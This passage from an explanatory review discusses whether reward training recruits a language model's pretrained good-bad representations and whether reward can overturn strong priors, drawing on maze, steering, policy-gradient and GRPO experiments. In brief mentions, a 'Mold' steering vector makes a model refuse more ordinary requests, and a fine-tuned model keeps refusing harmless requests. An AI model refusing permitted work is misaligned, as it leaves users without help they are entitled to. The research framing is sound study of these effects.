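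Averaging over the two roles removes any general advantage of one object, but it can hide that some objects are easier to associate with particular outcomes. In the classic example, from *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966), rats drank sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. Some then became ill from radiation or a lithium injection, and others received an electric shock. In later tests, the rats that had been ill mainly avoided the sweet taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise. Garcia (1981) recalls that a repeat with the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues gave the same pattern.

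The crossover rules out taste being the stronger cue in general, as *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) explains, and it also rules out illness being the stronger punishment. If the experiment had used only illness, taste might have looked like the stronger cue. In a maze, the equivalent would be an agent easily linking gold to reward and mold to punishment. Averaging over both assignments would hide this pattern, so researchers should also report each one separately.

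Domjan also criticises the 1966 experiment for having no untrained rats to show how much the animals would have drunk without training. A shock might also make rats wary of lights and noises for a while without any learned link, and Miller and Domjan did find such short-lived effects. In a later experiment, they gave every trained rat both a shock and an illness on successive days, with only one of them directly following the cue, and waited until the sixth day to test. The pattern was just as strong.

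Text left in the prompt is a language model's closest equivalent to the lingering effect of a shock. A model that has just read "-15" may respond differently to any unpleasant word, regardless of what training did to its weights, so the tests should start from a fresh prompt.

### Changing the reward partway through

In reward reversal, the designer rewards a single agent for choosing gold for a while, then switches the reward to mold. If the agent's choices follow the switch, they depend on the current reward and not only on the objects' names. Differences between separately trained agents can't explain the change, because the experiment compares the same agent before and after the switch.

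A slow switch from gold to mold is harder to interpret, because either the agent's original associations or its history of reward for gold could be holding it back. Researchers can separate these by training other agents in the opposite order, from mold to gold. If agents that chose their first tile equally often before the switch move to gold faster than to mold, the words' meanings are a plausible cause. The agents should be matched on how often they choose the first tile, not on the number of updates, because the same number may leave one agent at 95% and another at 75%.

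*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes training language models on a different pair of environments in both orders. One environment provides human feedback on conduct, and the other rewards only finishing the task. As a benchmark, the paper's theory describes an idealized learner that weights all its observations equally and needs about as many contrary observations to reverse a disposition as it needed to form it.

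This design needs more than one agent. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur, a language model tuned on data from psychology experiments, with rewards that appear only in its prompt. For 50 trials, one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the other option became the better one. Across runs that differed only in their random seed, Centaur's choices shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs they did not shift at all.

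### Separating reward from practice

Comparing a trained model with its untrained version measures all the effects of training, including those unrelated to which tile earned the reward. For example, an agent that learns to seek gold visits it thousands of times, and those visits alone might strengthen the preference.

Schulz (2026) separates the two effects in small pretrained models trained with rewards, in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. Two copies of Qwen3-0.6B play a game with two turns, answering A or B at each. One copy usually earns a reward for answering B and then A, and rarely for anything else. The other copy receives the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answers. The design follows experiments in which one dog could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, while its "yoked" partner received identical shocks that it could not control.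 After the game, both copies learn a new task with new answer words, and Schulz measures how much each improves from its own starting point.

The copies whose rewards depended on their answers improved by 4.02 points more than their twins, and they improved more in all eight pairs. But they had also practised the rewarded answer far more often, giving it in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for the twins. To measure the effect of practice, Schulz trained further copies to imitate the first group's answers without any rewards. The imitators gained 3.35 points more than copies that did no reward learning, and the rewarded copies gained 3.81 points more. Practice could therefore account for most of the benefit.

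A second experiment fixed every answer in advance, so both copies of the model trained on the same answers. They also received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards consistently followed a particular answer. That copy still learned a new task faster, by 8.67 points, in all 16 pairs. This is good evidence that the link between answer and reward has its own effect, at least on learning speed in a model this small. A maze version could send two agents along the same scripted routes, with equal numbers of visits to gold and mold, and vary only which visits earn the reward.

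This result also makes reward reversal harder to interpret. If a first round of reward training changes how fast a model learns in the next, a quick switch to mold doesn't necessarily mean the preference for gold was weak.

Training with random rewards is a simpler control. Clay and colleagues argue that the answers a model already gives most often also collect the most accidental rewards, so training may reinforce them. They report that the effect depends on which prompts the model trains on. The argument is not conclusive, since random rewards favour no answer on average once the program subtracts the group's mean reward, but chance movements can still add up over a long run. If a model trained on random rewards goes from choosing gold 60% of the time to 70%, a researcher shouldn't attribute those ten points to a reward for gold.

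### What to measure after training

An experiment can start by recording which tile the model chooses in the maze when the prompt omits the scoring rule and both tiles are equally far away. Counting choices gives a noisy measure of preference, so Schulz instead reads the probability of each possible answer directly from the model's output. This removes the sampling error and also detects preferences too weak to show up in a few dozen attempts.

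To test how far the change extends, the researcher could give the trained model a choice between gold and mold in a shop, a story or a game with different rules. A preference that appears only on the training board is probably a habit learned for that game rather than a new attitude to the object.

A researcher can also ask the model which object it likes. Its answers, like its choices, need to be compared with those of the untrained model, which will probably praise gold too. Han asked such questions about the maze emoji and found the results unclear. In a comment on the summary, Han guesses that the model does not "like" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, but adds that the team did not study this rigorously.

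Internal activations can reveal changes that choices and answers don't. The usual method is to compute a concept vector for the rewarded tile in both the trained and untrained models and compare the two. If a researcher defines the reward vector as the gold average minus the mold average, and the punishment vector as the reverse, the two are exact opposites by construction. Han and colleagues also included steps onto ordinary path tiles in the comparison, so the reward and punishment vectors could point in unrelated directions.

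These measures can disagree. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* gives the example of a model fine-tuned to stop expressing frustration. Its answers sound cheerful, but its private reasoning, confidence and refusals of harmless requests may be unchanged. Similarly, a model trained on mold might walk to mold in every maze and still describe it as disgusting. A researcher who measured only the walking would miss that the word's connotation had survived.

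Learning speed is also worth measuring because none of the other measures captures it reliably. On two of Schulz's four test targets, the copies with control over their rewards started behind their twins but learned faster.

### Steering in place of reward

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a critical review of the evidence for states like pleasure and pain in language models, proposes a test that uses no reward training, though the review reports no results for it. The test would check whether activity along the good–bad direction that Han and colleagues found in their maze-trained models can itself teach a model which tiles to seek.

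A model that has never trained on the maze would explore it in an ordinary conversation. After each move, the experimenter would steer the model along the direction to match the missing reward, strongly towards the good end for a gold tile, strongly towards the bad end for a mold tile, and slightly towards the bad end for a path tile. The text would never indicate that one tile is better than another. The experimenter would then stop steering and continue the conversation. If the direction works as a teaching signal, the model should now collect more gold and less mold than a model that received no steering.

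The experimenter would next reverse the steering, so that mold goes with the good end and gold with the bad end, and test again. If the steering acts as a teaching signal, the model should switch to mold. The reversal is needed because a direction extracted from a maze might contain a trace of the rewarded emoji itself, and steering with it could then draw the model to that emoji without any learning. In that case, the trace would still draw the model to the same emoji after the reversal.

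Williams adds two checks. Steering by the same amount in random directions would show whether any disturbance has the effect. The experimenter could also suppress the good–bad direction while a model learns from ordinary written feedback and see whether it learns less well. This would test whether the model needs the direction to learn, since steering alone can show only that the direction is sufficient.

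A positive result would be striking because the weights stay fixed. The only record of the steering would be the stored activations from earlier moves, which the model uses to choose later ones. A negative result would be less informative. As Williams points out, reward training changes the weights from outside and doesn't need an internal signal to do so. Reward training might therefore build on the direction even if the direction plays no part in learning within a conversation.

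## What does reward training build when the objects are close to neutral?

The main evidence for recruitment comes from Han, Chalmers and Izmailov's emoji maze. In *How's it going*, they argue that training connected the maze to a direction for success and failure that their language models already had from pretraining.

### A maze of rulers and rolodexes

The researchers call the rewarded ruler "Gold", the punished rolodex "Mold" and the receipt "Path". The models see only the emoji, not these nicknames, so the experiment doesn't test the words "gold" and "mold".

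As Williams describes the task, each turn's prompt gives the model's coordinates and the emoji to its north, east, south and west, and asks for one letter as the next move. The prompt in Li and colleagues' maze stated what each tile was worth, but this one doesn't mention a goal or the value of any emoji, so changes to its weights are the only way a model can learn that rulers earn reward. Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, a collection of models and vectors from a replication, gives the rewards as +20 for Gold, −10 for Mold and −0.1 for each step along the path. Tiles also "melt" into Mold after a visit, so retracing a route loses points.

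The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. The researchers trained it with Dr. GRPO, the method that compares each attempt with its group's average. They then computed a concept vector for each outcome, using the activations at the point where the model outputs its move:

*v*(Gold) = average activation in runs ending on Gold − average activation in the other runs

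They computed *v*(Mold) in the same way, then repeated both calculations in the untrained model to get control vectors, *u*(Gold) and *u*(Mold). Because the prompt shows the neighbouring emoji, a vector from either model can reflect which emoji lies ahead. Comparing *v* with *u* shows what training added beyond this.

### Nearly opposite vectors

After training, the Gold and Mold vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Africa reports that their cosine in the original experiment was about −0.85 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means perpendicular).

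The cosine of −0.85 is better compared with −0.5 than with zero. The "other runs" behind each vector include runs ending on Path, so the calculation involves three averages, which form a triangle. If the two groups being subtracted count equally, each vector points from the centre of the triangle towards one corner. If the three averages are also equally far apart, the angle between any two of these vectors is 120 degrees and the cosine is −0.5, even though no two outcomes are opposites. A cosine of −0.85 corresponds to about 148 degrees, so the Path average must lie roughly between the other two, as it would if the model represented the outcomes on a scale from bad to good.

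Another calculation supports this reading. Han subtracted only the Path average from the Gold and Mold averages. If the three averages were equally far apart, the resulting vectors would have a cosine of +0.5, but they were still opposed. Han describes the arrangement as more of a triangle than a straight line, so a single scale captures much of it but not all.

Africa reused the original maze and training code, so the replication checks the result more than the method. The figures are averages over each network's later layers. In early layers the cosine is strongly negative in every model, simply because Gold and Mold are different emoji.

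| Model in the replication | Cosine between the Gold and Mold vectors |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B, after 100 training steps | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, after 375 training steps | −0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 |

The larger Qwen model provides the best support, since its cosine moved from well above −0.5 to well below it during training. Qwen3-4B's cosine of −0.54 is harder to count as a success, though Africa does, because three equally distant averages would produce almost the same value. The Llama model never mastered the maze, and Africa suggests that the opposition appears only in models that do. That is plausible, but Llama was both the only failure and the only model from outside the Qwen family, so the difference could come from the model family instead.

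### Comparison with emotion concepts

Two opposite vectors could represent anything with two ends, so the researchers compared these two with emotion concepts, using a method from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions. They also removed directions that varied strongly in emotionally neutral text, which probably reflected something other than emotion.

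The first principal component of the 171 vectors, the direction along which they differ most, accounted for 26% of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated for pleasantness in an earlier study, positions along this direction correlated with the ratings at 0.81. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because even simple word embeddings might show a similar structure. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern outside Claude, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open-weight models.

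In the maze-trained model, the Gold vector fell on the positive side of this valence component and the Mold vector on the negative side. The control vectors from the untrained model did not divide this way. But Williams points out that the cosine between the maze axis and the valence component was only +0.12. Qwen3-4B's activations have 2,560 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so the overlap is probably not due to chance, though real activations are concentrated in fewer directions, which makes larger chance overlaps more common. The overlap is still small, with the two directions about 83 degrees apart, so most of what the maze axis represents isn't emotional valence.

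To see what else a vector may represent, a researcher can pass it through the network's output layer and check which words it makes more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the Mold vector promotes words for failure and impossibility. These words describe how an attempt went, which fits a maze better than words for sadness would.

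### What steering changed

Han and colleagues then steered models with the vectors on tasks that had nothing to do with mazes. They measured four behaviours:

- **Sentiment.** The model answered questions about its own state and about the maze emoji, and another language model rated the answers. Adding the Gold vector made them more positive, and adding the Mold vector made them more negative.
- **Confidence.** After a factual question, the model had to say whether its proposed answer was correct, "True" or "False". The Gold vector raised the probability of "True" and the Mold vector lowered it.
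- **Backtracking.** With the Mold vector added, the model fell into loops of self-doubt on mathematics problems, repeatedly announcing mistakes and starting again.
- **Refusal.** The Mold vector made the model refuse more requests, and the Gold vector made it comply with more.

Subtracting a vector had the opposite effect to adding it. These results are better evidence than the geometry because they show that the direction influences behaviour in settings very different from the maze.

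A direction that made the model lean towards "no" could also explain these results, since it would lower the probability of "True", increase refusals and fill a calculation with objections. Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation for the similar "value axis" they found in Qwen3-8B. When they asked whether an answer was *incorrect*, steering towards high value made "yes" less likely, so their axis tracks confidence in the answer rather than a general tendency to say "yes". The two axes have similar effects on confidence and backtracking, which makes a lean towards "no" a less likely explanation for the maze axis too, but nobody has shown that they are the same direction.

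The backtracking has another possible explanation. Visited tiles turn into Mold, so a step onto Mold can be a step back, and the Mold vector might partly encode returning to visited tiles. This wouldn't explain the changes in sentiment or refusal. The control vectors are also evidence against it, because the untrained model moved through mazes with the same rule and its vectors lacked the valence pattern.

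### Right and wrong answers

If the axis is part of how the model normally works, activations should also vary along it without steering. The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Activations lay further towards Gold when the model's answers were right and further towards Mold when they were wrong. The difference remained among answers given with similar confidence, so the axis does not merely measure confidence.

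In the mathematics test, however, the researchers took their measurement immediately after telling the model "That's right" or "That's wrong". The result therefore shows that the axis responds to feedback about success or failure, but not that the model could detect a wrong answer without that feedback.

Jiang and colleagues have evidence closer to that. Before Qwen3-8B gave a verdict on its answers to hard competition problems, their axis separated the answers it would label correct from those it would label incorrect. But this separation matched the model's own verdicts, not whether the answers were actually correct.

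### The swapped emoji

The ruler and the rolodex were not perfectly neutral. Even before training, the maze vectors slightly separated positive from negative emotions. The researchers attribute this to a small difference in the emojis' associations, which training might have amplified. The ruler's association with accurate measurement could also have given it an initial advantage.

Swapping the emoji's roles tests both possibilities. Suppose the Gold vector is a sum of two parts, *r* for the reward and *e* for the difference between the ruler and the rolodex:

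rewarded ruler: *v*(Gold) = *r* + *e*

rewarded rolodex: *v*(Gold) = *r* − *e*

The main effects followed the reward in both versions, which is good evidence that the axis doesn't come from a slight preference for rulers. If training had only amplified the emoji's associations, *e* would have dominated, and the vector for the rewarded rolodex would have behaved like a punishment vector.

But the sum is a simplification, because *r* may differ in size between the two versions. A ruler might be somewhat easier to connect with success than a rolodex, and *How's it going* describes the outcome only as robust, which doesn't settle whether *r* differed. Because the swap exchanges only the emoji, it also can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of other maze features that accompany the reward.

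In the remaining controls, the effects held across model sizes and families, with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and in models with and without instruction tuning. They also held whether training adjusted all the weights or only a small set of added ones (LoRA).

More surprisingly, the effects largely persisted under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs without any score. The +20 and −10 rewards are therefore not essential, and learning which moves are right seems to be enough to produce most of the change. Schulz's comparison with imitation is a similar reason for caution. The maze results are evidence about training towards a goal, of which reinforcement learning is one kind.

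This suggests that the Mold vector may represent "that was the wrong move" more than "that was punished". A well-trained model seldom steps onto Mold, so when it does, it is making a mistake by the standards of its training. Reward training and imitation would both teach a model to recognise wrong moves, which would explain why they have similar effects.

### The case for recruitment

Tests on the untrained model suggest that the direction existed before maze training, which the results so far do not establish. When Han and colleagues added the vectors from the trained model to the untrained one, they saw the same changes in sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal. Activations along the axis also tracked right and wrong answers in the untrained model.

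Adding the direction to the network had a coherent effect even before maze training, so the direction must already have influenced the network's behavior. If training had created the direction, later layers of the untrained network would not have been set up to respond to it, and adding it should have had no coherent effect. The untrained model's activations along the axis did not distinguish Gold from Mold, so training connected the existing direction to the tiles. The effects also appeared in models that had only been through pretraining, so the direction doesn't depend on instruction tuning either.

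The inference is sound but weaker than it looks, because maze training changes a network only slightly, so almost any direction that influences the trained model will influence the untrained one in much the same way. The result rules out a newly created mechanism, but the axis could still be either a single direction or several older ones, such as doubt, refusal and bad news, that training happened to activate together. Several directions activated together would also produce all four steering effects. The axis tracks right answers, which is some evidence that it is a single direction, but a doubt direction alone might track them too.

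Later studies support the claim that something of this kind exists early. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Africa co-wrote, describes several. Abdullah and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, the maze axis already makes up a small but reliable part of what a model can put into words, and that reinforcement learning enlarges this part. This amplifies an internal representation, which is different from amplifying a liking for some object. Berg and Kaiser found that directions for good and bad barely changed between versions of OLMo from different stages of its training.

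Berg and Kaiser's other finding is closer to recruitment, in which later training gives a representation from pretraining a role in the model's choices. In the pretrained version of OLMo-2-32B, hidden states representing good and bad had almost no influence on what the model chose. That influence emerged during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely.

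Jiang and colleagues saw something similar with objects chosen at random. They used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The chosen word had the highest projection on the value axis in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The change is modest, since another word still ranked highest in most trials, but it carried over to ordinary sentences containing the word, where the increase was about 25 times as large as for other words. When asked to use its preferred word in naming parts of a program, a model also wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as it did when steered towards high value. Models trained to avoid a word showed the reverse.

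None of this shows that a maze-trained model relies on the axis to choose its moves. Li and colleagues' deletion experiment comes closer, but it tested the model's response to announcements of good and bad outcomes.

### Preference, judgement or role-play

Han and colleagues call their axis one of "functional welfare", meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. "Functional" restricts the claim to behaviour, and they do not claim that models feel anything. Williams questions whether the evidence supports even functional pleasure and displeasure, arguing that it fits at least three other descriptions equally well. The dispute matters here because each description implies something different about what a model learns when it is rewarded for reaching a ruler.

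The axis might encode a preference, meaning what the model is disposed to pursue. If so, steering should make the model seek more of one thing and less of another. The four behaviours in the maze study don't test this directly, since doubting a calculation or refusing a request is not the same as avoiding an object. The model would also need separate values for its available moves to compare routes on such a scale, and the researchers don't report any. Williams suggests that the backtracking could at most reflect a simple choice between persisting and trying something else.

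Other directions do affect choices between options. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used the choices to give each activity a chess-style Elo score. Steering with the "blissful" vector on the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Gilg and colleagues, whose work Williams discusses, found a direction in the model Gemma-3-27B that controls choices between tasks. But deleting it left the model's natural choices almost unchanged, and the same approach failed in a larger Qwen model. The maze study doesn't show that its axis is a direction for preference, though such a direction may well exist.

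Williams's second alternative is a value judgement. A calm chess player can know that a game is going badly without feeling bad about it, and a model could similarly register failure without anything that works like displeasure. This description fits the maze results well, since it accounts for the words about failure, the response to "That's wrong" and the drop in confidence. It is also close to the researchers' definition of the axis. A footnote by Jiang and colleagues supports a similar reading of the value axis, which seems to reflect the model's confidence in its own course rather than the appeal of an object. The increase for trained words appeared when the model produced the word, but not when the word was in the user's prompt. Steering an option in the prompt towards high value also did not make the model pick it more often.

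Role-play is harder to rule out. A model that has learned from many stories how people behave after a failure might represent its assistant character as failing and write accordingly. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same emotion vectors for the assistant, the user and fictional characters, so those vectors aren't specific to the model's own situation. Williams proposes checking whether the maze axis also tracks how well someone else is doing when the model only reads about their attempts. The effects in pretrain-only models show that the axis doesn't depend on an assistant character from later training, but they don't rule out role-play, because a pretrained model can already portray many characters.

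Williams's objections are effective against the word "welfare", but they do little to weaken the case that training recruited existing representations, because a judgement of success that predates the maze is as much an existing representation as a state resembling pleasure would be. The objections do limit what one can infer about the ruler. The model might seek rulers in other settings if training tied the ruler to a preference, but it might not seek them outside the maze if training tied the step onto a ruler to a judgement of success.

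The little evidence on this point supports judgement. Han observed informally that the model did not seem to like the rewarded emoji outside the maze. This null result is expected if training changed the meaning of a move within the game but not the ruler's connotation.

### Objects that already mean something

Using near-neutral objects keeps the experiment clean but limits its scope. A ruler has almost no pleasantness for training to amplify, and a rolodex has almost no unpleasantness to overwrite, so training in the maze could hardly have done either to the objects' own connotations. The experiment did not test objects with strong connotations.

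If the tiles were the words "gold" and "mold", the untrained model's vectors would probably already align with emotional valence. Rewarding gold would then produce trained vectors much like those from the emoji maze, but part of their alignment would predate training. If the designer rewarded mold, the model would have to represent stepping on mold as a success while the word remained unpleasant. The reward and the connotation might occupy separate directions or partly cancel along the same one. The emoji swap can't distinguish these possibilities because it exchanges two objects that meant very little to the model before training.

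## Can reward overturn a prior that points the other way?

Reward can in principle overturn such a prior. Suppose a model almost always walks to gold and a designer starts rewarding it for walking to mold. As long as the model has some chance of choosing mold, the reward raises that chance. How long the reversal takes depends strongly on how small the chance is at the start, as a very simple learner shows.

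### The time to even odds

Suppose a learner chooses between mold and gold and has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If *p* is the probability of choosing mold, then mold's logit minus gold's equals the log-odds of mold, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Policy gradient methods move each logit in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give this slope for a softmax learner:

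slope = probability of the option × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose mold pays *D* more than gold. The average reward is then *pD* above gold's reward and (1 − *p*)*D* below mold's. The slope is therefore +*Dp*(1 − *p*) for mold and −*Dp*(1 − *p*) for gold. With a learning rate of 1, each training step adds these slopes to the logits, so the log-odds of mold grow by

2*Dp*(1 − *p*) per step.

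The probability itself changes by *p*(1 − *p*) times the change in log-odds, which gives a rate of 2*Dp*²(1 − *p*)². Adding up the time from the starting *p* to one half gives

*T* = [1/*p* − 1/(1 − *p*) + 2 ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)] / (2*D*).

When *p* is small, the term 1/*p* dominates and *T* is roughly 1/(2*Dp*).

| Starting probability of mold | Steps to even odds (*D* = 1) | Approximation 1/(2*Dp*) |
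|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 500 |

The probability barely changes for most of this time. Starting from 0.001, the learner takes about 250 of its 506 steps to reach 0.002, then goes from 0.1 to 0.5 in only the last seven. A developer who stopped after 400 steps would probably conclude that the reward had no effect.

Mei and colleagues prove that a softmax learner trained with exact gradients always converges to the best option, whatever its starting probabilities. But the guarantee gets weaker as the best option's probability falls, and with more than two options, training can make the best option less likely at first. In one example, three options give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner starts by choosing the worst one 94% of the time. If the best option starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the learner gets close to the best policy within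 about 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, it first settles on the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 steps to leave. The same could happen in a maze if a pleasant-sounding tile gave nearly as much reward as mold.

The slowness comes partly from the update rule. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) weights each update by how improbable the chosen action was, so that a rare success counts for more. For simple bandits, the paper proves that the time to escape an initial preference for the wrong action then grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against the right one. Starting the right action at 0.1% instead of 10% would then make the escape about three times as long, compared with 76 times in the table. The proof doesn't extend to networks in which options share parameters, although one such network did recover faster with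 the new rule in an image task.

Some training recipes can make a prior permanent, because they penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. For the two-option learner, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

final log-odds = starting log-odds + *D*/β.

With *D* = 1 and β = 1, a learner that starts at 10% mold settles at 23%, however long training lasts. With β = 0.04, a more usual value, the log-odds can shift by 25, enough to overturn almost any prior.

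### GRPO and the groups that teach nothing

The simple learner knows the exact average reward, but a developer training a language model has to estimate it from a group of attempts, as Dr. GRPO does in the maze experiments. Standard Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also divides each attempt's difference from the average by the spread of the group's rewards. The result is called the advantage:

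advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Learning on the Job* (2025) calculates how much signal a problem gives when the groups are very large and the reward is either success or failure. The average size of the advantage is greatest when the model's success rate, *p*, is 50%. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, this average is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the same factor that slowed the simple learner. With the division, it is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which shrinks more slowly as *p* approaches 0 or 1. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about ten times as large with the division as without it.

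The division helps only if a group contains a success. With groups of eight and a 0.1% chance of choosing mold, more than 99% of groups contain no mold attempt, and zero divided by anything is still zero, so those groups produce no update. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how common this is in pretrained models trained with rewards. The study used 64,000 prompts with eight attempts each per training step. On many of the harder prompts, the model went long stretches of training without a correct attempt, and the weaker model wasted more prompts this way. The paper proposes adding hints to the prompt during training while leaving the reward unchanged. In a maze, the hint might be that the mold tile is worth trying.

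A prior can cause the same stall on a problem that isn't hard, as in the earlier example of a model that nearly always picks gold. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trains a language model to decide when to intervene, points out that confident mistakes produce groups of identical wrong answers. The model therefore gets no signal on the examples where it most needs one.

Even when rare successes occur, they can have too little effect. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO seldom reinforced correct solutions that the model was unlikely to produce. The GRPO formula doesn't favour likely solutions, so the paper suggests that the cause may be the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Its remedy is to reduce the reward for correct solutions that were already likely.

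### A key, a hammer and a known prior

Testing these ideas properly requires knowing both the model's prior and the right answer, and neither is known for an ordinary chatbot. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues therefore trained small language models from scratch on games they wrote themselves.

Each game takes place in a room where up to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit. Two tools lie next to each obstacle, for example a key and a hammer. In a normal game, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed game, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces the word "nothing" in both kinds of game, so the player can't tell from one failure with the key which kind it is in. The player earns a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit.

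If a fraction ν of locks have changed, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one has, after *k* failures of the key:

π(*k*) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^*k*)

For ν = 5%, the probability π that the hammer works starts at 5% and rises to 21%, 57% and 87% after the key has failed once, twice and three times. On the last permitted try, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The key is still more likely to win after one failure (63% against 21%), but the hammer is more likely to win after two (57% against 35%). A player who wants the reward should therefore try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

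The models learned from 9 million games played by a scripted player that hedged. After each failure, it switched to the hammer with probability π(*k*) instead of always taking the better bet. The main model had 10.7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a modern chatbot, and a vocabulary of 108 words and symbols. Before reward training, it copied the player's hedging almost exactly. Reward training then used GRPO, without the division and without a KL penalty.

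| Share of locks changed | Failures so far | Ideal belief | Chose hammer before | Chose hammer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Training moved the models' choices towards the better bet in both directions. This happened even though the key wins most games and so earns most of the rewards, which could have strengthened their original preference. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible player.

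But by the definitions used for gold and mold, these results show reward amplifying a preference, not overturning one. In every row of the table, reward made the model more likely to choose an option it already chose more than half the time in that situation. After two failures, for instance, it already slightly favored the hammer. The models had learned when the key stops being a good choice, and reward made them choose accordingly more often.

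### When the model rarely tries the hammer

A second set of experiments tests a real conflict between the prior and the reward. The researchers replaced most of the scripted players with ones that kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which is too late to win. This reduced the early switch in the training games from 1 in 23 decisions after two failures to 1 in 23,000. The hammer was still the better choice after two failures, but the models now started with a strong tendency to use the key.

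The researchers did 210 reward training runs across seven levels of rarity, with ten base models per level and groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts. They counted a rule as learned if the probability of switching rose by more than five percentage points. At the most frequent level, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch on most of the nine tested rules. With groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs did. In these runs, reward taught the model to use an option it had chosen about 4% of the time, which is a change against the prior.

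When the training games showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of the 90 runs learned it. Training strengthened the prior, cutting the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half. This fits the broader argument in *Echo Chamber* (2025) that reward training amplifies what pretraining taught.

The two-option learner can't explain this fall, because its better option always gains. The likely reason is that a network uses the same weights in many situations. Using the key is right at the start of a game and after one failure, and rewards in those situations can also strengthen using the key after two failures. Similarly, if a model in a maze earned rewards for choosing pleasant objects on most boards, those rewards might strengthen its preference for gold on the few boards where mold earned a higher reward.

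Because the rules share the same model weights, learning to switch on one rule can also help the model switch on others. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on no rule, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one rule during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had presumably learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures, though the researchers haven't looked inside the models to check. If connotations behave the same way, a model rewarded for choosing mold over gold might also start choosing other unpleasant objects, but nobody has tested this with the key-and-hammer method.

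### Counting the groups that succeed

Runs with the same settings often ended differently, and larger groups did worse even with the same total number of attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain both with a quantity they can calculate before training. If a single attempt at some problem has a probability *q* of switching to the hammer and winning, the chance that a group of *N* attempts contains at least one such success is

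1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. Among the 400 runs that started from a base model, those with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of learning the switch. The chance was about one in ten with 10 expected successful groups and about nine in ten with 80.

Large groups are wasteful because they leave fewer groups in which the hammer could win. The standard budget for a run was 102,400 attempts, which makes 25,600 groups of four but only 400 groups of 256. Only about 5% of problems have a changed lock, so a run with groups of 256 should have at most about 20 groups in which the hammer could win. One group may contain dozens of winning attempts, but the extra winners add little because the group already favours the hammer. With the most frequent switch, only 1 of 10 such runs learned it.

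More training also let runs learn the switch at the 1-in-232 level, where none had learned it on the original budget. Ten runs got four times that budget and another ten got eight times. Fifteen of the 20 learned the switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. In this setting, then, reward training failed to discover options because the budget was too small. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that it would take about 40 times the original budget for half the runs to learn it.

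The same arithmetic applies to a maze in which the model picks mold in 2% of attempts. About 15% of groups of eight contain a mold attempt, so 35 successful groups would take roughly 235 groups. If the model picks mold in only 0.01% of attempts, it would take about 44,000 groups. The threshold of 35 comes from the key-and-hammer game, so probably only the ratio between these two figures carries over to the maze.

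The experiments also suggest some practical steps:

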